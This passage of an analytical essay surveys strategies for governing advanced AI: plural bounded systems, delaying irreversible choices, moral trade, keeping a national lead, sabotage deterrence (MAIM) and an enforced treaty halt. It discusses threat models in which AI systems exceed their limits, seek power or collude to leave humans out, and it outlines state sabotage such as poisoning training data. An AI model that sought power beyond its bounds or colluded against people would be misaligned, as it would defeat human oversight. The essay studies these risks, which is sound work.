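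**Responsiveness** means that affected people can contest a result and get it corrected. For instance, an honest advertiser wrongly blocked by the new rules would need a way to appeal. Tang also wants communities to write their own tests of AI models, based on the harms and benefits they have experienced. Civic AI, the project's website, treats these first four parts as a loop, in which the institution learns from complaints about one decision what to notice next.

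**Solidarity** extends the loop across many organisations by making cooperation the easiest option. A Utah law requires social media platforms to let users take their contacts to a competitor, so a platform can't keep people just because their friends are there. Tang also proposes a registry that would show whether a real person stands behind an AI agent without revealing who that person is. Taiwan has an early version of this, which requires buyers of social media advertisements to prove their identity.

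The last part, **symbiosis**, limits each AI system to one place or purpose. Tang calls such a system a kami, after the Shinto spirits of particular rivers or trees, because a river's guardian has no ambition to run the forest. People would enforce the limits with caps on resources, expiry dates, agreements not to expand, and a new democratic decision before any system took on more. Where two kami overlap, they would follow shared rules of conduct (federation), and the most local one able to solve a problem would handle it (subsidiarity).

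Symbiosis is the part that plural power depends on. The other five could improve life even if a single company ran everything, as long as it listened well and repaired its mistakes. Symbiosis is also the hardest to guarantee, because an AI system that exceeds its limits may gain an advantage over systems that stay within theirs.

### Between domination and erosion

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discusses divided power in terms of freedom. She borrows the contrast between dynamism and stasis from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. Dynamism means constant creation, discovery and competition, while stasis means a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner sees a preference for stasis in parts of the AI safety community. Her examples include the assumption that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects,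 perhaps only one, and a 2023 campaign to license the training of frontier models.

She takes the dangers of AI seriously and describes them as threats to dynamism. People might use AI to seize power and keep it, AI systems might take over, or humans might gradually hand over control of their future. She thinks society will still have failed if it prevents these outcomes by massively concentrating power.

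Postrel's rules for a dynamic society let people act on their own knowledge, protect criticism and competition, and allow smaller groups to make more specific rules of their own. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways, and they permit lasting, enforceable commitments. Toner concludes that transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and independent audits fit these rules well. Amodei's waiting period would restrict competition, but as one short rule for every developer, it would leave officials much less discretion than a board that licenses each training run.

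Toner admits that she doesn't have solutions. Her approach is weakest against what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", an invention that destroys civilisation by default unless someone exercises extreme control. She thinks humanity is probably doomed if such inventions exist, and that many dangers depend more on how society handles them. That is reasonable as a general attitude to technology, but it won't satisfy readers who think superhuman AI may be a black ball.

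In a 2026 essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Nora Ammann, another AI safety researcher, described the problem as a narrow path between two failures. In the first, one actor or a tight coalition gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. In the second, nobody wins, but competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help actors compete. A company might hand one decision after another to AI because its competitors have, until people no longer control anything. A remedy for one failure can cause the other. Merging all the AI laboratories would end their race but create a potential dictator, while breaking them up could make the race fiercer.

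Ammann's path relies on coalitions of people and AI systems that leave every member better off. Many such agreements never happen because it is too difficult or expensive to find out the facts, work out what one wants, negotiate terms and check that the others comply. AI could make all four tasks easier and cheaper. A coalition could then use some of its gains to defend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, making it a less attractive target, and some to increase prosperity, giving others more reason to join. Ammann assumes that AI keeps improving gradually and that no one dominates for at least a few more years. She also guesses that the world favours defenders, though she calls this an empirical question. The plan would fail if any actor had a decisive strategic advantage.

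She accepts that trade may leave the gains unequal. If Alice starts with two units and Bob with one, and both double their resources every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This may be acceptable if they want resources to live well, but much less so if they may fight, because Alice is always twice as strong.

### The objection from competition

Some of the most serious criticism of Tang's proposal came from plex, a commenter who has worked in AI safety for about a decade. In comments on the published text of Tang's talk, and then in a recorded conversation, plex argued that powerful AI systems tend towards "convergent consequentialism". A consequentialist system, in this sense, chooses its actions by predicting their results and steering towards the ones it prefers. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so such a system will also steer towards gaining power.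 Plex expects systems without limits to outgrow a kami unless something guarantees that it and all its successors stay within their limits.

This can happen even if no system hates people. Suppose two AI-run companies start out equal and each doubles its resources every year, but one then spends a twentieth of its total on human needs. Its resources grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, while its rival's grow by a factor of 2. The generous company holds 37% of their combined resources after ten years and only 7% after fifty. It is vastly richer than at the start and could still support people lavishly, but only if its rival leaves it alone. Regulation may not help much, because a rule that each company must look after 100,000 people would encourage it to find the cheapest arrangement that meets the rule. In plex's view, powerful AIs might also agree among themselves to merge their goals and leave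 humans out, because humans have little to offer.

Tang's first reply is to point to symbiogenesis, the evolutionary process in which separate organisms merge into a new one. The mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and both partners have prospered. Tang hopes that people and AI systems can combine in a similar way and be more stable than a lone maximiser. But as plex objected, people might survive such a merger with almost no influence over the whole, just as a mitochondrion doesn't decide where the animal goes.

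Another reply is to change the environment in which the systems compete. Tang concedes that a bounded system is unstable where attack is easier than defence, and wants to accelerate defensive technologies until defence is easier. Limits would then put a kami at little disadvantage, because a more ambitious neighbour could not take what it had. This answer is coherent, and Ammann's plan depends on the same condition, but neither of them shows that it can be met before very powerful systems arrive.

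Tang also thinks people can make unbounded systems unprofitable and disreputable, as they did with Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol set a deadline for phasing it out before the alternatives were commercially viable at scale. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the replacements cost companies fairly little and, as plex pointed out, nobody has ever held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Civic AI now says more bluntly that asking monopolies to be nicer won't work and that governments must make cooperation more profitable, through measures such as data portability and public purchasing. Those measures could change how a company behaves in its home market but wouldn't restrain a rival state's military.

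The objection has gaps. Another commenter argued that updating one enormous network might take so much energy that many specialised systems would be more efficient, which could slow convergence. Tang's best reply may be the order of the steps. People would first learn to control today's recommendation algorithms, then use them to coordinate better, and only then build more powerful systems. If they found that the next step was unsafe, they would stop. Both agreed that this would be a good outcome. Stopping would avoid the contest between bounded and unbounded systems, but every major developer would have to do it, and that depends on the joint decision about pace that companies and governments are struggling to make.

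### Does plural power need a common enforcer?

Tang accepted that if a newcomer ignores the rules and nobody can punish it, whoever spent nothing on tending gardens wins. All of these proposals rely on some form of enforcement. Leibo and colleagues want sanctions, Toner's rules include enforceable commitments, and Ammann's coalitions need monitoring. The Taiwanese assembly's recommendations took effect through a law with penalties. Within a country the state can enforce the rules, but there is no higher state to enforce them on the United States and China.

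However, an enforcer does not have to be a ruler. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which plex offered as a fairly successful utopia, many superhuman Minds run a civilisation together and would unite against any one of them that did something repulsive. Real powers could copy this without sharing the Minds' values. They would need to agree on a few prohibitions, most importantly against dominating the others, and have enough combined strength to enforce them. Even rivals that each want to rule can agree to ban domination, as long as each thinks it might lose a struggle for power.

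Restraining a power that breaks the rules can require most of the others to act together. If one of five equal powers breaks the rules and grows until it holds 40% of their total strength, the others are left with 15% each. All four together can outweigh it by 60 to 40, and three can by 45 to 40, but two cannot. Each of the four would prefer to leave the resisting to the others, and they have to notice the breach while there is still time to act. This is a serious problem because, as plex remarks, moving towards an unbounded system is easier to hide than to detect.

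Keeping many centres of power therefore seems to require common enforcement of a few rules, but not agreement on values or a single authority. This is hard to arrange at the frontier of AI. Only two states lead, and the rest of the world may not be strong enough to discipline either, so each would have to help enforce the rules against the other. Within each country, the government can stop a company from dominating. But a government that can shut down any training run also has the means to dominate its own citizens, who will need courts and elections strong enough to restrain it.

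## The case for delaying irreversible choices until people have reflected

Dividing power stops one actor from settling the future alone, but several actors can still jointly make a mistake that nobody can undo, such as letting whoever first reaches the solar system's resources keep them for good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want people to put off choices like this until they have had time to work out what they value.

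### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill call this period of reflection "the long reflection". An Oxford research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes a period of reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its future is low and stays low. People then reflect, and only afterwards set about achieving humanity's potential. Ord asks people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a hostile post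 by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the three-stage plan at length.

Ord speaks of a period of reflection lasting centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested a million years, on the grounds that time is not scarce. That may be true for a civilisation, but people who are ill now have very little time, and their deaths during a delay would also be irreversible.

### Viatopia

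MacAskill now prefers a broader idea than the long reflection. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, he uses "viatopia" for an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare without knowing its destination, just as a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do in life can still see that a good education would help.

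He defines viatopia more exactly in a note. The definition uses the estimates a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would make today of how well the future could go and how likely each possibility is. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile, so there is a one in 10,000 chance of doing better. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of getting that outcome for certain.

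Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. A perfectly safe society that is certain to reach an outcome worth 30 does not qualify. A society with a 60% chance of the best outcome, a 20% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of something worth −100 also fails, because its expected value is 40. Many people would hesitate to aim for the first society, and MacAskill separately lists very low catastrophic risk among the things a viatopia might need.

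He intends the idea for people with many moral outlooks. An outcome includes the whole history that leads to it, so someone can hold that nothing a dictator imposes is near-best, however pleasant the result. He thinks the world is a long way from viatopia. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it might be.

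MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and with piecemeal reform. Utopians decide what a perfect society looks like and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs repellent. Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one by one without a general view of where society should go. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. One reformer might speed AI up to fight disease, while another might slow it down for fear of losing control. Popper's followers could reply that anyone afraid of irreversible mistakes should want small steps. That is a good reply where small steps are possible, but letting AI systems design their own successors may not be a small step.

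MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might need starts with things that would help a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, enough coordination to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and low catastrophic risk. To steer well, he suggests, a society should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, structure collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. Finally, it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This stability conflicts to some extent with keeping options open, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are partly locked in, along with any errors in their design.

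### Commitments that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes practical ways to keep options open. The simplest is to make major new laws and institutions expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI greatly speeds up events, they could expire after a certain amount of computation has been done instead of on a set date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

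MacAskill's modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A global agreement on AI could start the same way. But an expiry date keeps a choice open only if the parties still have real power to choose when that date arrives. If one country has become much stronger under the interim terms, it may be able to dictate the permanent ones.

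MacAskill would also delay the division of space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country with a temporary technological lead could make itself permanently dominant by seizing resources that nobody owns, without attacking anyone. States could agree now on limits that take effect only when the space economy is 1% as large as the Earth's. Hardly any officials expect the space economy to grow that large soon, so they might agree to the limits.

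Slowing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would delay many irreversible choices at once. A country with a clear lead could keep humans involved in each decision, or it could choose not to pool its companies' computing power, since pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. MacAskill doubts that governments can easily enforce limits on progress that comes from software alone. He is more hopeful that leaders will want to slow down, because people at the top of the present order have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months.

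All these measures fail if somebody seizes power, so he also wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and armed forces to buy their AI from several suppliers.

### Paretotopia

Rivals will accept a delay more readily if they have little to gain from seizing resources first. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that AI could bring this about by making everyone enormously richer. He uses "Paretotopia" for the range of outcomes in which all parties gain a great deal.

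Suppose two parties start with half a unit of resources each. If the total grows by 50% and one of them takes 90% of it, the other has only 0.15 units and is much worse off than before. If the total grows to 1,000 and one of them takes 90%, the other has 100 units, which is 200 times what it started with.

Trying to take everything is also a bad gamble. Suppose two rivals each hold 1 unit of resources and AI will create another 1,000. If they share, each ends up with about 500. If they fight, each has an even chance of ending up with about 1,000 or only 1. For illustration, Drexler assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

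| How a rival values resources | Sharing | Fighting at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm (base 10) of the amount | 2.70 | (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.50 |
| In proportion to the amount (linear) | 500 | (1,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 500.5 |

With logarithmic utility, sharing is far better than fighting. A rival would do slightly better by accepting 32 of the 1,000 units than by fighting. With linear utility, sharing and fighting are practically equal, and the half unit in favour of fighting comes from the rounding. The argument therefore holds only if returns diminish or war is destructive enough to shrink the prize. Forethought makes a similar point when it tells the United States that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie, though the two are worth exactly the same to a country with linear utility.

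Even with logarithmic utility, a rival more than about 90% sure of winning would prefer to fight for everything. Paretotopia is therefore weak protection against an actor that already has a decisive strategic advantage.

People's appetite for comfort probably has steeply diminishing returns, but Forethought lists other desires that may not. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Others may want more than their rivals have, and two rivals can't both have more than each other, however wealthy they are. States often think about military strength this way. Drexler recognises the problem, as people object to others' wealth partly because its owners tend to use it against them. He hopes for weapons so clearly defensive that they would end the arms race. Ammann's and Tang's plans depend on a similar condition.

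In 2018 governments would not have taken growth on this scale seriously. Drexler still wanted researchers to draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments would have something to adopt when events discredited their existing plans.

### Trading across moral differences

Some people want incompatible things on principle, and more wealth won't change that, but they may still be able to trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses the term for trades that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. In its first example, Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the trade makes the world better.

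Outright opponents can trade as well. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam. People who disagree about the pace of AI could look for a similar deal. For instance, those who want faster cures might accept slower development of frontier models in exchange for much more public money for medical research that uses existing models.

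Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea of trade to the far future. Most people might use the Milky Way for a society that fits ordinary ideas of a good life, while a small group of utilitarians might use every other reachable galaxy to create as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways, such as two believers who each want the universe to worship a different god, because they have little to offer each other.

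The main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat, and to assure her, he could put money in escrow that he would lose if he cheated. She also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can prove. Ord points out that moral trade can even encourage bad behaviour, because someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

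Forethought warns that even a few threats that people carry out could ruin an otherwise excellent future, because producing suffering may take far fewer resources than producing enough good to make up for it. If a society spends 99 units of resources well and 1 unit on carrying out threats, and that unit does as much harm as 100 units do good, the society is worse than nothing. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Scrupulous people are also less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat were carried out. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that one would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

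They also give a reason not to wait too long before bargaining. People who are not yet rich might accept a comfortable life as their share and leave the distant galaxies to whoever wants them. Once comfort costs them almost nothing, they may start to want galaxies too, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

### Would it take a world government?

Hanson thinks the long reflection would be stifling. In Overcoming Bias he points out that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that society could undo only with enormous difficulty. No single decision produced cities or small families, for example, so there was no moment when anyone could have paused to reflect. Stopping such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says this control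 would deserve the name "world government".

Hanson also expects that people would grow used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection period required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, perhaps forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, adds that creating such a government might itself be one of the momentous choices that the reflection was supposed to precede.

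In *The Precipice*, Ord already answers Hanson's fear of an oppressive regime. He guesses that existential security needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he fears that a single world state could turn totalitarian. Such limited constraints would certainly be less oppressive. But if they covered only a few dangerous acts, the gradual changes Hanson describes would continue, and people's values might be very different by the end of the reflection. Ord's supporters should probably accept that, because the alternative is the regime Hanson fears.

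MacAskill replies that the reflection may not take long, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of it in a short time. For this reason, he leaves duration out of the definition of viatopia. Such fast reflection would make a permanent freeze less likely, but it would also mean relying heavily on AI for the thinking. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important choices. Most of Forethought's proposals fit within that concession, so his strong objection to a pause of thousands of years has little force against a treaty that expires after 20 years.

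Some readers defended the original idea in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that even a reflection that never ended would be better than extinction caused by AI, and that people could adapt to it because most of history was very static by modern standards. Another doubted that it could help with AI at all, because the reflection would take centuries and the most important choices about AI will probably come within the next century or two. This objection seems right about a reflection that lasts centuries. For reflection to influence those choices, much of it has to happen before anyone builds the AI systems involved.

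### Who is the "we"?

A reader of MacAskill's viatopia essay objected to its use of "we". The reader argued that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would already have had it. Most people can't or won't take part, in the reader's view, and those who do can't agree on anything important. The same objection applies to Ord, who asks readers to picture humanity as a single coherent agent.

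Ord means this only as a useful point of view, but the complaint does weaken any plan that waits for agreement. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill also support it. Like Leibo and colleagues, they reject the expectation that reflection will lead everyone to the same values, and they add that people may not act on what they conclude. After countless years of ethical thought, someone might decide that his partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but most people in his position would still buy their partner a birthday present.

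This is less of a problem for viatopia than for the long reflection, because several of viatopia's conditions don't need a consensus. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, none can impose its ideals on the others, and people are free to leave. Victoria and Paul traded without settling whether animals matter, and the members of Intelsat could sign interim terms without agreeing on the permanent ones.

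A delay needs wider agreement than a trade does. If two people fail to agree on a trade, others can still trade. But if every government except one agrees to leave the solar system alone, the last one can take it, and the others lose the choice they wanted to postpone.

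## The case for relying on power, deterrence and enforcement

Several writers on AI expect at least one state or company to pursue superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, regardless of any treaty the others sign. They think an agreement binds such an actor only if somebody can punish it for refusing. Some want a coalition of democracies to hold that power. Others count on rival states being able to wreck each other's AI projects, or on a treaty that its members enforce against members and non-members alike, using force if necessary.

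### Keeping a lead and negotiating from it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. He expects an intelligence explosion that would fit many years of progress into months, so a lead that looks small beforehand could become enormous. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. He thinks the military advantage would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

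A lead could also leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner compares this period to running a war rather than launching a product. Evidence about a system's safety will sometimes be ambiguous, and leaders will have to decide whether to delay the next training run. They can hardly risk a delay if their rival is a month behind.

Amodei proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain clear military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer served them better than competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies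 keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. He calls the plan his current guess and expects it to be very difficult.

The case for this strategy rests on bargaining power. China has little reason to accept limits on AI if it expects to win, and much more if it expects to lose but can still share the benefits.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) updated the argument in May. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs). ChinaTalk estimates that the gap without any copying would be near the bottom of that range. Anthropic also cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts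 on safety, but thinks they will go best while the American advantage is large. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimates deserve some caution. But Amodei's later call to pace frontier AI development also relies on a lead, because a country needs one to slow down without falling behind.

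In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts with specific dates have held up better on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and that export controls have been looser than Aschenbrenner expected. Others reject the whole strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that it is against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics.

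### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the most careful version of that criticism in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two assumptions behind a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

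The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw this coming would have good reason to attack first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hoped to contain. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but it probably couldn't hide the huge data centres it would need. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a China that can't steal American models has more reason to bomb the data centres.

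The second danger is losing control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because other states could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. After such a leap, engineers would have very little time to adapt their methods of control to a system able to defeat every army in the world. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans and could use it to destroy the democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect.

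If both states understand this, Katzke and Futerman argue, each prefers mutual restraint to a race, and will race only if it expects the other to. This has the same structure as Landemore and Tang's stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

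Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation rational.

The payoffs are only an illustration, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 0 for a state that holds back alone. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that state could lose its independence. With −100 in place of the 0, the United States would have to be about 93% sure of Chinese restraint before holding back itself. If a race were nearly as disastrous for everyone, at −90 each, the figure would fall to about 56%, still far above 11%. A decisive advantage would make both racing and misplaced trust dangerous, so verification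 probably has to be better than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

They are fairly optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could examine without learning much about a country's armed forces. They draw on research which found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, and when neither the army nor the economy depends on it yet. AI in general fails both conditions, but they think superintelligence may meet them until somebody builds it. That looks less certain in 2026, because the most capable models are also commercial products and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

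Supporters of a lead can avoid part of this criticism by giving up the idea of a single decisive victory. Anthropic now writes that "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an "eternal 1991" than against a lead that a country uses to negotiate a slowdown. But both strategies begin with chip controls and rapid scaling, so Beijing may not be able to tell which one it is facing.

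The entente still has to negotiate with each new member, and eventually with its adversaries, over what they will receive and give up. An adversary will also want to know what would hold the entente to its promises once the adversary has stopped competing. Military superiority makes that assurance harder to give, because it leaves the entente with less to fear from breaking its word.

### Deterrence by sabotage

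Rivals might also restrain each other without anyone winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

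If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to disable the project before it finished. The Americans might lose control of the superintelligence, endangering everyone, including China, or they might keep control and have China at their mercy. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain from starting one.

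Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive actions that starts with espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent they cite is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The later steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

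The threat is credible mainly because attacking a data centre is much cheaper than defending one. No data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival would then have years to interfere during construction, and a bribed employee could still sabotage the site.

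MAIM requires less trust than any of the other proposals. The two governments don't have to like each other, share values or agree on how hard superintelligence would be to control, because each has a reason to stop the other from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write.

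Hendrycks and colleagues make nearly the same prediction as Katzke and Futerman, that rivals would attack a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the prospect of an attack to prevent the project, while Katzke and Futerman fear that the project will go ahead and the attack will start a war. Which of them is right depends largely on whether each government can tell what the other is doing and how it would respond.

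A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that deterrence can work at all when the first to finish takes everything, because each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other finish first, even if both knew it might destroy them. MAIM can address this problem, but only if a rival notices the project in time to sabotage it before it is finished, since sabotage at that stage doesn't depend on anyone being able to retaliate afterwards.

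### What each side has to see

MAIM can deter only if each government can detect the other's dangerous projects and tell them from ordinary AI services. Each must also know what the other will not tolerate, and believe that it would respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want this readiness to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

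Hendrycks and colleagues don't say exactly where the red line should be, and they list the definition of thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution. An obvious candidate is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But companies are likely to approach that point gradually. Anthropic writes that frontier models increasingly conduct AI research and will help to build their own successors. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when this had become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a state should expect an attack if *any* rival finds its project too risky, which in practice lets the most nervous government set the limit.

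Sabotage is also hard to attribute. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage for the saboteur, who can do severe damage with little diplomatic fallout. But the same uncertainty makes secret sabotage a bad way to send a warning, even if it delays a project. Suppose a Chinese training run produces a poor model. If American hackers caused it and nobody finds out, China learns nothing about American red lines and tries again. If a software bug caused it and Chinese leaders blame the United States, they may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

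The less escalatory means of deterrence may also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI could improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage hardly works. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A nuclear-armed government might reasonably, but wrongly, doubt that a rival would bomb its data centres.

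Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but the companies don't seem to act as if it does. In May 2026 Anthropic called the year a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, although under MAIM a rival would be ready to disable any project that broke away. Perhaps deterrence starts to work only when superintelligence looks close. Everyone would then have to understand the deterrent very quickly, when leaders were most afraid.

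Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for maintaining MAIM involves agreements, although they say it stabilises relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations". In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that nobody will fortify giant data centres. They also want rivals to clarify the ladder of escalation and accept inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, AI inspectors might examine its code and report only whether it was complying. The threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to ask for these agreements, but somebody still has to work out the terms. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, so the rivals will eventually have to negotiate a way out of it too.

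### An enforced halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think neither a standoff nor a lead is nearly enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. If they are right, it makes no difference who builds it, and a lead is useful only as a reason for others to listen.

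Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt development until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The researchers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so readers don't have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. They reason that regulators of nuclear plants and other dangerous industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

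The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It also limits how many chips anyone can run without supervision, measured against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Training run from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
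| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| Cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the maximum, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

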